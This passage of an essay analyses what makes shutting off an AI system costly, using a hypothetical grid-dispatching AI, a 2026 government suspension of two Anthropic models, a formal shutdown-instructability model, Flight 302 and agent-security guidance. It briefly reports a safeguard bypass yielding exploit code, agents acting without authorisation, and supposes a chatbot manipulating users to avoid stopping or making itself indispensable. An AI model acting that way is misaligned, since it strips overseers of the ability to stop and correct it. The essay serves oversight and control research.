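Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the usual argument for the off switch assumes people can interrupt a dangerous activity without creating a greater hazard. This is usually true of a new system, because nothing depends on it yet, but it becomes less true as other services connect to it.

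A blackout shows how the damage spreads. Telephones need electricity, and ambulances, banks and delivery firms need telephones. Phone failures can also prolong the blackout, because the grid company can't call its retired dispatchers, and a longer blackout drains the phone network's batteries.

Effects like these can make C grow faster than the number of services involved. Suppose ten services rely on the grid's AI system and each loses 5 when the system stops, for a total of 50. If every pair of failures adds another 1, the 45 pairs bring the total to 95. With twenty services the total is 100 plus 190, or 290, so doubling the number of services roughly triples C. Real networks are less regular. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the functions a component supports matter more than its number of connections, and that alternative suppliers and emergency procedures can stop a failure from spreading.

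Each service that comes to depend on an AI system has little reason to think about the harm a future shutdown would do. A hospital that scraps its generator because the AI system has made the grid so reliable saves money every year. It also increases the harm the overseer would do by switching the system off, but that harm doesn't appear in the hospital's accounts, and the overseer may never hear about the generator.

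The people who would suffer from a shutdown have a reason to oppose it, so people who say "we can switch it off" may disagree about who "we" are. Governments that disapproved of how banks had behaved before 2008 still rescued many of them, because letting them collapse would have ruined people who had done nothing wrong. An overseer who wants to stop the grid's AI system will face similar objections from hospitals and shops. Many of them may agree that the system is behaving badly but still want someone else to bear the consequences of stopping it.

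### Skills that nobody practises

When a machine takes over a job, people can lose the ability to do it even if nothing goes wrong. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method that safety engineers have used for decades. In this method, safety means keeping a system within set limits. An analyst first lists the losses, or real-world outcomes to prevent, and then the hazards, or states of the system that can lead to those losses.

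On the grid, one loss would be patients dying in a blackout. A hazard would be having nobody who can balance the grid by hand. That hazard begins when the region no longer has enough trained dispatchers for a shift, perhaps years before any patient is in danger. Barrett and colleagues note that an AI system can create a hazard even when it works exactly as its developers trained it to.

The cost of losing skills may not rise steadily. Suppose the company needs six dispatchers to run the grid by hand. It employs ten, and two leave each year. After two years it has six and C is still close to zero, but after three years it has four and C jumps. Measuring C every year would give no warning, because the first four departures don't change it.

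There may be a second jump when the last dispatcher leaves, because the company then has to find a teacher before it can train newcomers. The first day of a blackout is equally bad with or without a teacher, but the blackout lasts longer without one. At 80 a day, the total is 2,400 for a 30-day blackout and 24,000 for a 300-day one. A count of staff can also be misleading, since a dispatcher who hasn't balanced the grid for five years may not be much better at it than a trainee.

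Barrett and colleagues report a distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Lost skills can lead to the passive kind, which Kaczynski predicted and which troubled Joy. Barrett and colleagues also cite work by Jan Kulveit and others on gradual disempowerment, in which society's growing dependence on AI slowly deprives people of influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. If so, a region that no longer needs its dispatchers also has less reason to listen to them, including when they warn that nobody else can do their job.

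Sienicki and Sienicki say that an organisation with no workable alternative to a system may keep its legal authority over it while its effective control weakens. Their paper is conceptual, so it explains how this could happen but doesn't show how often it does. They also say control need not weaken, because organisations can keep other ways of doing the work.

### Income and fixed bills

A company that sells access to an AI model loses income when it switches the model off, and this loss can grow quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Switching off everything it sells would therefore have cost the company about $13 million a day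 in 2025 and about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026.

Bills that continue during a shutdown add to the pressure to keep systems running. The Journal reports that Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $31 billion from Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". Spread evenly over ten years, this would be about $69 million a day, which Anthropic would owe even if all its models were off. Companies sign such contracts because they expect demand to grow, so the cost of switching off can rise before demand does.

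These bills give Anthropic a reason to hesitate over a long shutdown, but a short one would hardly threaten to ruin the company. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. A small firm with the same ratio of bills to income and no savings might not survive a month-long shutdown.

Lost income is a poor measure of C because some of it is other people's gain. Customers who can't use a model keep the money they would have paid for it, or spend it with a competitor. The owner's loss matters mainly because the owner often decides whether to switch the model off.

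### Rivals that keep running

How far an AI developer falls behind by stopping work depends on whether its rivals stop too, whereas a blackout is equally bad for a region whatever the neighbouring regions do. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. If it alone stops for three months, its lead shrinks to three months. If both stop, its lead is still six months. Each may therefore refuse to stop alone even if both would be willing to stop together.

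This cost grows as the race gets closer, since a month's pause would use up a three-week lead but only a small part of a two-year one. It is also the main cost of pausing the training of a model that nobody uses yet, because the pause delays the developer without interrupting a service that anyone relies on.

Anthropic appears to see its own position this way. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever others do, but wants any further slowing of frontier AI to apply across the industry. He also reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems help improve their successors. A prospectus has to warn investors about competition, so this is better evidence of how the company describes the cost than of how large it is.

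An army that has no way to spot incoming missiles except an AI system takes a risk whenever it switches the system off, because an enemy who learns of the shutdown can attack during it. A storm might also arrive while the grid's AI system is off, but only by chance.

### Users who don't want a replacement

A spare system reduces most of these costs, but it may not help someone who is attached to the original. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, even though GPT-5 was better by most technical measures, and some described the change as losing a friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

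OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests, so users' attachment probably delayed the withdrawal by about six months but didn't prevent it. OpenAI was still able to withdraw the model in August 2025, and had just done so when it decided that keeping it off wasn't worth the anger of paying customers.

Users' attachment to a system is an especially awkward cost when it comes from the behaviour that people want to stop. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users too much. People may grow fond of a model that tells them what they want to hear, so more of them may object to a withdrawal as the fault gets worse. The grid's AI system doesn't attract this attachment, since few people care which program dispatches their electricity.

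It is unclear how much of the users' distress counts toward C, the cost of shutdown. Someone who had stopped seeing friends and talked only to GPT-4o had no alternative left when it was withdrawn, and being left with nobody is a shutdown cost. Someone with plenty of friends who also enjoyed the chatbot mainly lost a benefit, but they might grieve too, and grief doesn't fit well into either category.

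### The order of 12 June

In June 2026 a government used an off switch on some of the most capable AI models then on sale. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the main dates:

- **9 June:** Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and its users were working on defence against cyberattacks.
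- **12 June:** The US government applied export controls to both models. Anthropic suspended access for everyone.
- **26 June:** The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- **30 June:** The government lifted the controls, after 18 days.
- **1 July:** Anthropic restored access to both models.

The Commerce Department issued the order, which National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

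The order applied to foreign nationals both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well.

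Officials wanted to exclude one group of users, but the only quick way to do that was to exclude everyone. If Anthropic had already known which users were American, those users need not have lost anything. C depends partly on how precisely people can choose which users to cut off, and a company that has never needed to make that choice may not have built the means to do so.

The same problem would be far worse if a dangerous system had spread across many computers and people could stop it only by shutting down the networks that connect them. That would also cut off card payments, emergency calls and access to hospital records. The cost would then depend on how much people relied on the networks, even if they hardly relied on the AI system itself.

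### What the suspension cost

Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure doesn't show that the suspension was like the loss of a major public service, because people had had access to Fable 5 for only three days, and having access to a model is different from relying on it. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* says developers and companies in India had only recently begun experimenting with the models.

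All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, which was sold before Fable 5 came out. Most customers could go back to what they had used the week before. In the terms used for the grid, they lost a benefit but still had a working alternative, so C was probably small for them.

Some customers may have had a harder time. National Law Review warned of interruptions at firms that had built Fable 5 into their products, especially if their software switched automatically to the newest model. It advised companies to check their internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems for connections to the suspended models. A firm that has to search for such connections doesn't know in advance what a shutdown will stop. It might have come to rely on a model within three days without anyone deciding to.

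NDTV reported that the shutdown disrupted many businesses that relied on AI for critical operations. It quoted Chandrakant Agrawal, who runs the software company AppSquadz, as saying that a sudden restriction can disrupt whole business processes that companies have redesigned around AI. That is plausible for a firm that has used a model for years, but few firms can have redesigned a critical process around Fable 5 in three days. NDTV gave no measured losses.

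The partners using Mythos 5 may have lost more than other customers. They were using it to find and fix weaknesses in software, and the first group to regain access went without it for two weeks. If it was as much better at this work as Anthropic claims, the order would have left some weaknesses unfixed for longer, slowing some of the defensive work against the cyberattacks it was meant to prevent.

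Some individual customers had paid for access they didn't get. According to *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, a Vietnamese report from VTC News that draws partly on Reddit posts, Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who bought or upgraded a subscription between 9 and 14 June. Some users in the United States said they received nothing. Users in the European Union had more success because a law lets them cancel digital services within 14 days.

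Anthropic's own losses are harder to estimate. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) describes the shutdown as "commercially costly" but gives no figure. At its average rate for the first half of 2026, the company would have taken in about $1.6 billion from all its products in 18 days. The suspension could have cost it only part of that, because it kept selling every other model.

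Later results don't show a large loss either. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter, growth that thezvi considers slow by Anthropic's standards. He blames customers' dislike of some of its other models, strong competition from OpenAI and the rules on keeping customers' data that came with Fable 5. Nearly all of the suspension fell in the second quarter, so any income lost then would make third-quarter growth look faster.

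The suspension may have done more harm to Anthropic's reputation. According to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company lists the June order among the business risks in its prospectus and warns that similar measures could happen again. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, estimated that the order had reduced the chance of Anthropic's shares going on sale before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. It thought the main reason was that the company would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice. Anthropic has since published its prospectus, so any delay may be short.

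According to NDTV Profit, critics said the shutdown gave Chinese open-source developers valuable time to catch up. But eighteen days is a short time to close a gap, and Anthropic's engineers could presumably keep working on other models. The critics' argument would be stronger for a suspension that lasted a year.

### How access came back

The government restored access after Anthropic changed its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones, and says the classifier stops the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often when people are writing or repairing software, so users still faced some disruption after the models came back.

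Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* describes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which mentions a commitment by the company to cooperate with officials on "protocols and standards" for later models. Anthropic also says it will give officials earlier access to powerful new models, tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

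This is the best real example so far of the argument that whoever can end an arrangement can attach conditions to it. After officials stopped the model, Anthropic changed its safeguards and made promises about future models. But Anthropic says that it worked closely with the government on the new classifier, and that Commerce Department researchers tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Some of the promises also continue work that Anthropic was already doing with the government, so we can't credit every change to the shutdown.

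The government was also in a much stronger position than the grid's overseer, because a shutdown that mostly hurts other people is easier to threaten and carry out. Anthropic lost sales and its customers lost access, while the officials who issued the order kept their own electricity, income and jobs. They had some reason to care about the wider harm, and they seem to have done so, since US organisations were the first to regain Mythos 5.

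We also can't tell from this case whether Anthropic would have accepted the same loss voluntarily. It disagreed with the order and obeyed because the law required it to. Without government involvement, an AI company that finds a fault in its most profitable model has to decide for itself whether to give up the income.

It is also unclear how much harm the suspension prevented. Anthropic tested the exploit from Amazon's report on eight other models, some much weaker, and says every one could produce the same code. If that is right, anyone who wanted the code could get it elsewhere while Fable 5 was off, including from Opus 4.8. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Business Standard cites reports that US officials also feared foreign groups could study or copy the models. The suspension might have done more to prevent that than to keep the code secret.

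The June case shows that people can withdraw a very prominent AI model within hours despite the expense, and OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o shows that they may reverse a withdrawal when customers object. Neither case is much like the grid, because nobody is known to have relied on any of these models as the only means of running an essential service. The consequences that would most deter an overseer were therefore missing.

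Sienicki and Sienicki list six things that affect people's ability to intervene, and all but one were favourable in June. Anthropic knew where the models were running and could see that they had stopped, and the government had clear authority over the company. Few important functions depended on the models, and customers had other models to fall back on. The exception was the ability to isolate the relevant part, because the company couldn't separate foreign users from the rest. A case with high dependence and no fallbacks would be a far better test.

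### Does a second supplier solve the problem?

Switching off one supplier's system need not be very costly if the customer can move to another supplier. Agrawal drew this lesson from the suspension, and compared it to the way companies spread their cloud computing over several providers. Competition can lower C without government planning, since rival suppliers want the business and have good reason to make moving easy. If three firms sold dispatching systems that could each take over the grid within minutes, the overseer could disconnect a misbehaving system at little cost, even though the company had no dispatchers.

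This is a strong argument against the view that dependence on AI must make every off switch costly to use, but it is weaker when the suppliers are likely to fail together. Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, both will be unavailable on 0.01% of days, or about one day in 27 years. If a common cause stops both on 0.5% of days, the customer will have neither on nearly two days a year.

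The events of June give some reason to worry that a single cause could interrupt several AI suppliers at once. While Anthropic's models were under restriction, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. Existing OpenAI models remained available, so nobody lost both suppliers. But NDTV notes that many of the systems Indian technology firms build for clients rely on a handful of US companies, all of which could receive similar orders. A Mumbai firm that has contracts with three of these companies has some protection if one model fails, but much less if the US government restricts access.

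Suppliers also want it to be hard for their own customers to leave, while wanting their rivals' customers to be able to leave easily. A supplier that trains its dispatching system on ten years of a region's data, and doesn't share the data, is hard for its customers to replace. And if a large supplier had to stop suddenly, its competitors might not have enough computing power to serve all of its customers right away.

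An easy replacement can also make the switch less useful. If people can use a model to find weaknesses in software, and several other models can find the same ones, stopping the first will disrupt its users little but also do little to protect the public. Replacement will solve the problem if the danger is specific to one system, such as one that puts factories before hospitals, and the new system doesn't do the same.

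Competition also leaves the region dependent on AI dispatching as a whole. A region with three dispatching systems and no human dispatchers can manage without any one of the systems, but not without all three. If it discovered a fault that all AI dispatching systems shared, C would be 80 a day again, however many suppliers it had.

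## What would make an off switch usable at a tolerable cost?

Carey and Everitt count the cost of stopping a machine as part of whether people control it. In their model, an AI system acts, a human may then ask it to shut down, and the system responds. H = 0 means the human asks for a shutdown, and S = 0 means the system shuts down, along with any other systems it has set to work. U is how well off the human ends up, with 0 as neutral. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which might manipulate a user into staying or open a new chat window after the user has asked it to stop.

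They call a system "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions. U₀ is the human's payoff if the system shuts down, and E is an average over possible outcomes.

- **Obedience:** the system always shuts down when the human asks. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where "do" means that we make the request happen whatever led up to it.
- **Vigilance:** the human asks for shutdown whenever it is needed. If E[U | what the human knows] < E[U₀ | what the human knows], then H = 0.
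- **Caution:** shutdown leaves the human acceptably off on average, so E[U₀] ≥ 0.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable system gives the human an average payoff of at least 0, which is neutral. When she expects to do better with the system off, she asks it to stop (vigilance) and it does (obedience), so she gets the shutdown payoff. Otherwise, she gets either that payoff or one she expects to be at least as good. On average, then, she does at least as well as if the system always shut down, and caution means that always shutting down would give her an average payoff of at least 0.

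On the grid, the shutdown payoff is −C, and without caution the proof guarantees only that the average payoff is at least −C. If C is 80, the AI system could leave the region 80 a day worse off than it was with its old staff, even if the system is perfectly obedient and its overseer is perfectly vigilant.

A high shutdown cost therefore rules out caution and, less obviously, undermines vigilance. Vigilance requires a shutdown request only when the human expects to do better with the system off, which almost never happens when C is 80. An overseer who never asks can then count as vigilant without protecting anyone. The cost can also make an overseer fail to be vigilant, if they can't face causing a blackout and don't ask on the rare occasion when they should.

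Carey and Everitt included caution because a system could otherwise avoid shutdown by "making itself indispensable", though the grid's AI system became indispensable without trying to. They also study a weaker property called non-obstruction, which holds if the human does at least as well with the system as under a shutdown, even after her wishes and instructions change. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, as long as the changes don't make her less vigilant. Non-obstruction doesn't require caution, so a region could depend completely on a system that satisfies it. Almost any system compares well with shutdown if shutdown is dreadful, which limits how much this result helps a defender of the narrow view, who might otherwise welcome it.

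Caution has weaknesses too. It concerns an average, so a grid that people could run by hand all summer but not in January might satisfy it, even though the overseer couldn't switch the machine off in January without intolerable losses if a fault appeared then. It also depends on where we put 0, which Carey and Everitt let people set at whatever level they require. A region that could tolerate losing 10 a day could accept a C of 5 but not of 30.

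They add that pulling the plug on an advanced system may be dangerous, and give the example of "a system in charge of an electricity network". They write that a system that shuts down would ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. For an electricity network, this requires a user who is able to take control of it.

### Where a machine comes to rest

Engineers try to design dangerous machines so that they end up in a safe state when something breaks. Air pressure holds the brakes off on many trains, for example, so a burst pipe stops the train.

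Switching a machine off doesn't always make it safe. The reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down automatically when an earthquake struck in March 2011. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. The tsunami that followed the earthquake knocked out most of the power for cooling, and three cores melted. The shutdown had worked, but the plant still needed pumps, electricity and people for a long time afterwards.

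IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways to stop:

- **Category 0:** cut the power to the moving parts at once.
- **Category 1:** use the power to bring the machine to a stop, then cut it.
- **Category 2:** bring the machine to a stop and keep the power on.

Cutting the power at once is fine for a small drill. A heavy saw blade may spin for a long time unless the motor brakes it, so category 1 is better for the saw. A crane that lifts scrap metal with an electromagnet needs to stay powered or it will drop the load. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

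The standard covers physical machinery, but the grid's overseer has similar options. A category 0 stop would disconnect the AI system immediately and leave the power plants following their last instructions as demand diverged from supply. In a category 1 stop, the system would first start some spare plants and move the others onto a simple schedule that people could manage, then disconnect. In a category 2 stop, the system would stop sending instructions to the plants but keep supplying forecasts to the control room.

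The drawback of the gentler stops is that they rely on the machine that people have just decided not to trust. A system with a faulty model of demand might choose the wrong plants to start. The company can limit the damage by cutting the system off after ten minutes, but some faults need a faster response. Axios reports that OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". That seems sensible for agents that can stop without causing harm, but much riskier for a system whose work someone has to take over.

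### Flight 302

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX flying from Addis Ababa to Nairobi, crashed about six minutes after takeoff on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The pilots had used the switches that cut electric power to the stabiliser.

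The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) records that at 05:40:00 the software began moving the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1. Lower numbers mean more nose-down. Twenty seconds later the software began moving it again, to 0.4, and the pilots used their own electric controls to bring it back to 2.3. At 05:40:35 the first officer called for the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. Six seconds later the software sent another nose-down command, but the stabiliser didn't move because the pilots had switched the machine off.

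But the switches also left the pilots with only a hand-operated wheel for moving the stabiliser, as Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* explains. The stabiliser was still far from its position before the software intervened. The engines stayed near take-off power, and the recorded speed rose from about 305 knots to the aircraft's limit of 340, which increased the force of the air on the tail. The first officer tried the wheel and said it wasn't working. For about two and a half minutes, the pilots pulled back on their controls to hold the nose up. The flight recorder then shows two brief uses of the electric trim, which could have moved the stabiliser only if the pilots had turned its power back on. Within seconds the software pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

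Investigators disagree about how much the pilots could have done. *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (AviationPros, 2023) reports that the Ethiopian investigators blamed only Boeing and found that the MCAS software had put the aircraft in an "unrecoverable" dive. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) held that if the pilots had used enough electric trim to counter the software, the forces on their controls would have been manageable even with the switches in cutout (AIN, 2022). It also wanted the probable cause to include the airline's failure to prepare its crews (Flightradar24). The French investigators agreed with the findings about MCAS but wanted more analysis of what the crew did early in the flight (BEA press release, 2023).

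The NTSB essentially argues that the pilots needed a category 1 stop, using the power to put the stabiliser in a good position before cutting it. If so, how much they gave up by using the switch depended on what they did in the few seconds before. That was a lot to expect of two people while a warning device shook the captain's controls and their instruments showed different speeds.

The design of the switches made the pilots' choice harder. On the previous generation of 737, pilots could cut off the automatic trim and keep the electric trim they operated themselves. On the MAX, either switch cut off both. The pilots could still fall back on the wheel, which would have turned easily in an inspection on the ground, but they needed it at high speed with the stabiliser badly out of position, when it was much harder to turn.

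### Keeping the work going

A fallback is the people, skills or simpler systems kept ready to do the essential work while the machine is off. It needn't be as good as the machine. The grid company could fall back on a fixed schedule that runs more power plants than necessary, which would waste fuel but keep the hospitals supplied.

People can respond to more surprises than a fixed schedule allows for, but they need practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft when something goes wrong. The grid company could have a small team balance the grid by hand one day a month. If service on that day is worth 95, against 110 with the AI system running, each practice day loses 15, which averages 0.5 a day over the month. Weekly practice would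 lose about 2.1 a day.

Practice days are also rehearsals for a shutdown. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off some of its own servers at random during working hours, so that engineers are at their desks when they discover what depends on those servers. A rehearsal on the grid might reveal that a hospital has scrapped its generator, or that the only copy of the emergency phone list is on a computer the AI system manages.

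Often the overseer doesn't need to stop the whole machine. Suppose the company builds its system so that one part runs the power plants and another decides whom to cut off in a shortage. If the second part would cut off hospitals before factories, the overseer can switch it off and use a printed list that cuts off hospitals last. The first part keeps running, so the shutdown doesn't cause a blackout. A partial shutdown won't help if the fault affects both parts, and the company has to plan for one when it builds the system.

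Spare capacity can also make a machine harder to stop. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that software engineers consider a single point of failure a devastating criticism of a design, and discuss how to keep systems running even if someone pulls the power supply. Running three copies of the grid's AI system would make it more reliable, but the overseer would have to switch off all three, and any fallback would have to work without them.

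A second supplier can be a fallback if the company can move to it quickly. The company could insist on owning its operating data in a format other suppliers can read. It could also let the second supplier run a tenth of the region all year, so that the supplier's staff already know the grid and its software is already set up for it. These arrangements cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, which makes them easy to cut.

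### What a fallback is worth

Suppose C is 30, as it was with only a few retired dispatchers to call on, and a proper fallback would lower it to 5. By the earlier formula, with the same invented figures, the fallback would raise the switch's value from 0.17 to 2.62 a day. The region should therefore be willing to pay up to about 2.45 a day for the fallback, including practice. That is about 895 a year, or roughly nine days' worth of electricity. Monthly practice would use a fifth of this budget, and weekly practice would use most of it.

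The overseer would use the switch on 22.7% of days instead of 2.3%, and would need less evidence to justify using it. For a suspected fault that would cost 100, a probability of about 14% that the fault is real would be enough, instead of 36%.

A partial fallback adds little to the value of an off switch. Reducing C from 80 to 30 adds only 0.17 a day, whereas reducing it from 30 to 5 adds 2.45, and removing the last 5 adds another 1.33. A lower cost saves money only when the overseer uses the switch, and overseers rarely use an expensive one. A company that tries a cheap fallback and sees little improvement might wrongly conclude that a better one isn't worth buying.

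If the machine's performance varies twice as much from day to day, the same fallback is worth about 6.2 a day, so the region should spend more on fallbacks for machines it understands less well.

The formula also leaves out that the fallback helps when the AI system breaks down by itself and makes the threat to switch the system off credible sooner. If the supplier is greedy, cutting C from 30 to 5 might save the region up to 25 a day, ten times the fallback's value as protection against faults.

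### Advice for people who run AI agents

On 20 August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice followed several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* mentions a government-backed assessment in July that ran ten evaluations and found 19 cases of agents taking actions that involved real people or organisations.

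The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, organisations may need to block the agent's network access and cut its connection to the AI model behind it, as well as end the program.

Most of the advice is to limit what an agent can do before anyone stops it. Organisations should first decide how much autonomy the agent needs. They should run it in a closed environment (a sandbox) that controls what it can reach, and block network connections by default. Each agent should have its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and credentials that expire as soon as practical.

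Narrow permissions can make an agent less disruptive to stop, as well as safer. Suppose a hospital has one agent that books appointments, orders supplies and answers patients' emails. If it starts ordering far too many gloves, stopping it will also stop the bookings and the emails. If the hospital had given each task to a separate agent with its own login, staff could stop the one that orders supplies and leave the others running.

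The NCSC also suggests running experiments during office hours at first, when more people are watching, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. Running an agent only in office hours means the organisation has to manage without it every evening, which may stop people from coming to rely on it around the clock. Once the agent runs all night, good controls are still evidence that staff can stop it, but not that anyone can do its work.

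Earlier guidance from May deals more directly with dependence. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC and agencies in Canada, New Zealand and the United States helped to write, tells organisations to consider lower-risk ways of dealing with repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value, which then need no fallback. The NCSC's summary, which New Business republished, recommends starting small and using agents only for low-risk tasks. It also recommends giving the people responsible for agents both the authority and an incentive to intervene. The incentive is harder to provide, because a sales manager who will miss a target by stopping an agent has a reason to wait even with the authority to stop it.

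Being able to undo an agent's work limits the damage from stopping it late. *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, recommends being able to reverse an agent's actions as soon as something looks wrong, and keeping backups on disconnected drives that the agent can't reach. These measures can restore deleted files, but they can't undo emails that customers have already read.

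All this is good advice for office software, which usually does no harm once it stops. But an immediate halt is a category 0 stop, the most dangerous kind on the grid. An organisation whose agents do essential work could follow all the advice on halting them and still have nobody to take over the work.

### Why people let fallbacks go

Fallbacks get worse when nobody uses them. Suppose the chance that the grid's fallback works falls by 5% each month after a rehearsal. After a year it is about 54%. If we round this to 50%, C is equally likely to be 5 or 30, for an average of 17.5, and the switch is worth 0.77 a day. This is much closer to its value with no fallback (0.17) than with a good one (2.62), because an overseer who doubts the fallback will hesitate to use the switch even when the fallback would have worked.

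A rehearsal shows whether the fallback works. An overseer who knew this would have a switch worth either 2.62 or 0.17, with equal chances, for an average of 1.40. The knowledge alone adds about 0.62 a day. A rehearsal that loses 25 would make up that loss in about 40 days if the fallback stayed in the same condition, and sooner if the company repaired whatever the rehearsal found broken. Decay is therefore a better reason to keep testing fallbacks than to do without them.

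Competition is a more serious objection. A company that keeps dispatchers as a fallback has higher costs than a rival that dismisses them, and customers can't see the difference until something goes wrong. Most of the benefit also goes to other people. If the company bears a fifth of the region's losses, a fallback worth 2.45 a day to the region is worth only 0.49 to the company, so the company will refuse to spend 1 a day on it even though the region would gain more than twice that. The rival isn't necessarily reckless, since the fallback would lose it money. A rule that applied to every company would remove the rival's advantage, and a large customer who paid extra for the fallback might do the same.

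People can't take over some work at a slower pace when they switch off a machine. The Eurofighter Typhoon, a combat aircraft, is deliberately unstable in flight, and its computers correct it faster than any pilot could. It has no manual mode, but its designers gave it four flight-control computers so that it can lose one and keep flying. For work like this, the fallback has to be another machine, preferably a simpler one that people understand better and that doesn't share the first one's faults. People can then switch off either machine, but they still need one of them running.

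A fallback also doesn't prevent a rival from gaining ground during a shutdown. An AI developer that pauses its training, for example, can keep serving every customer with its older models and still lose its lead.

### What an inspector could measure

An inspector who throws the switch to check that it works could learn much more by staying until the power comes back. Three measurements would give a fair idea of whether the switch is usable:

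- **Time to restore essential service:** how long it takes, from the moment the overseer throws the switch, until every hospital, water pump and home has power again without the AI system.
- **Losses in a rehearsal:** what the region loses compared with an ordinary day under trained staff, including losses to people who aren't the company's customers.
- **Date of the last rehearsal:** when the company last ran the grid without the AI system, and for how long.

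A regulator who judges companies only by how quickly they restore power after a shutdown can prefer the one whose shutdown costs more. Suppose one company restores power in ten minutes but then provides a poor service that loses 20 a day, while a slower company loses 80 on the first day and 2 a day after that. Over 30 days, the shutdown costs the first company 600 and the second 138.

Companies could also make the tests too easy. A rehearsal on a mild Sunday in May, with every dispatcher warned a month ahead, would reveal little about a shutdown under harder conditions. The regulator should therefore decide what counts as essential, and should sometimes choose the date. It can't reasonably demand a full shutdown on the coldest night of the year, because patients might die. It could start with one district in good weather, move on to larger areas and worse conditions as the results allow,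 and use a simulator for the worst cases. The simulator will miss some problems, so some uncertainty about C will remain.

A company with no fallback can't hold even a small rehearsal without blacking out a district, so it will probably ask for an exemption. Its application should explain how much harm the rehearsal would do, which would give the regulator a first estimate of C.

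## What do laws and bills require of an off switch?

A regulator can demand a rehearsal or a fallback only if a law allows it. Most laws and bills on AI off switches cover whether a switch exists and who can order its use, but few address the people who rely on the machine.

| | Must a switch exist? | Who may order its use? | Must anyone weigh the costs? | Must anyone prepare for the outage? | Position in late 2026 |
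|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 14** | Yes, for high-risk systems | The people assigned to oversee the system; regulators can also order it off the market | Only through a general duty of proportion | In part: the system must halt in a safe state | Law, but this duty applies only from December 2027 |
| **California's SB 1047** | Yes | The developer | Yes, if critical infrastructure is at risk | No | Vetoed in 2024 |
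| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Yes | The company or the Secretary of Homeland Security | When officials write the rules, but not when they order a shutdown | Only if the rules require it | In a House committee |
| **AI Emergency Button Act** | Yes | The company | Its sponsor described no such duty | Its sponsor described no such duty | Stalled in the Senate |
| **California's 2026 recommendations** | Yes | State officials, if the company refuses to act | Indirectly: officials must choose the least restrictive measure | No reported duty | Awaiting legislation |

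### A stop button in European law

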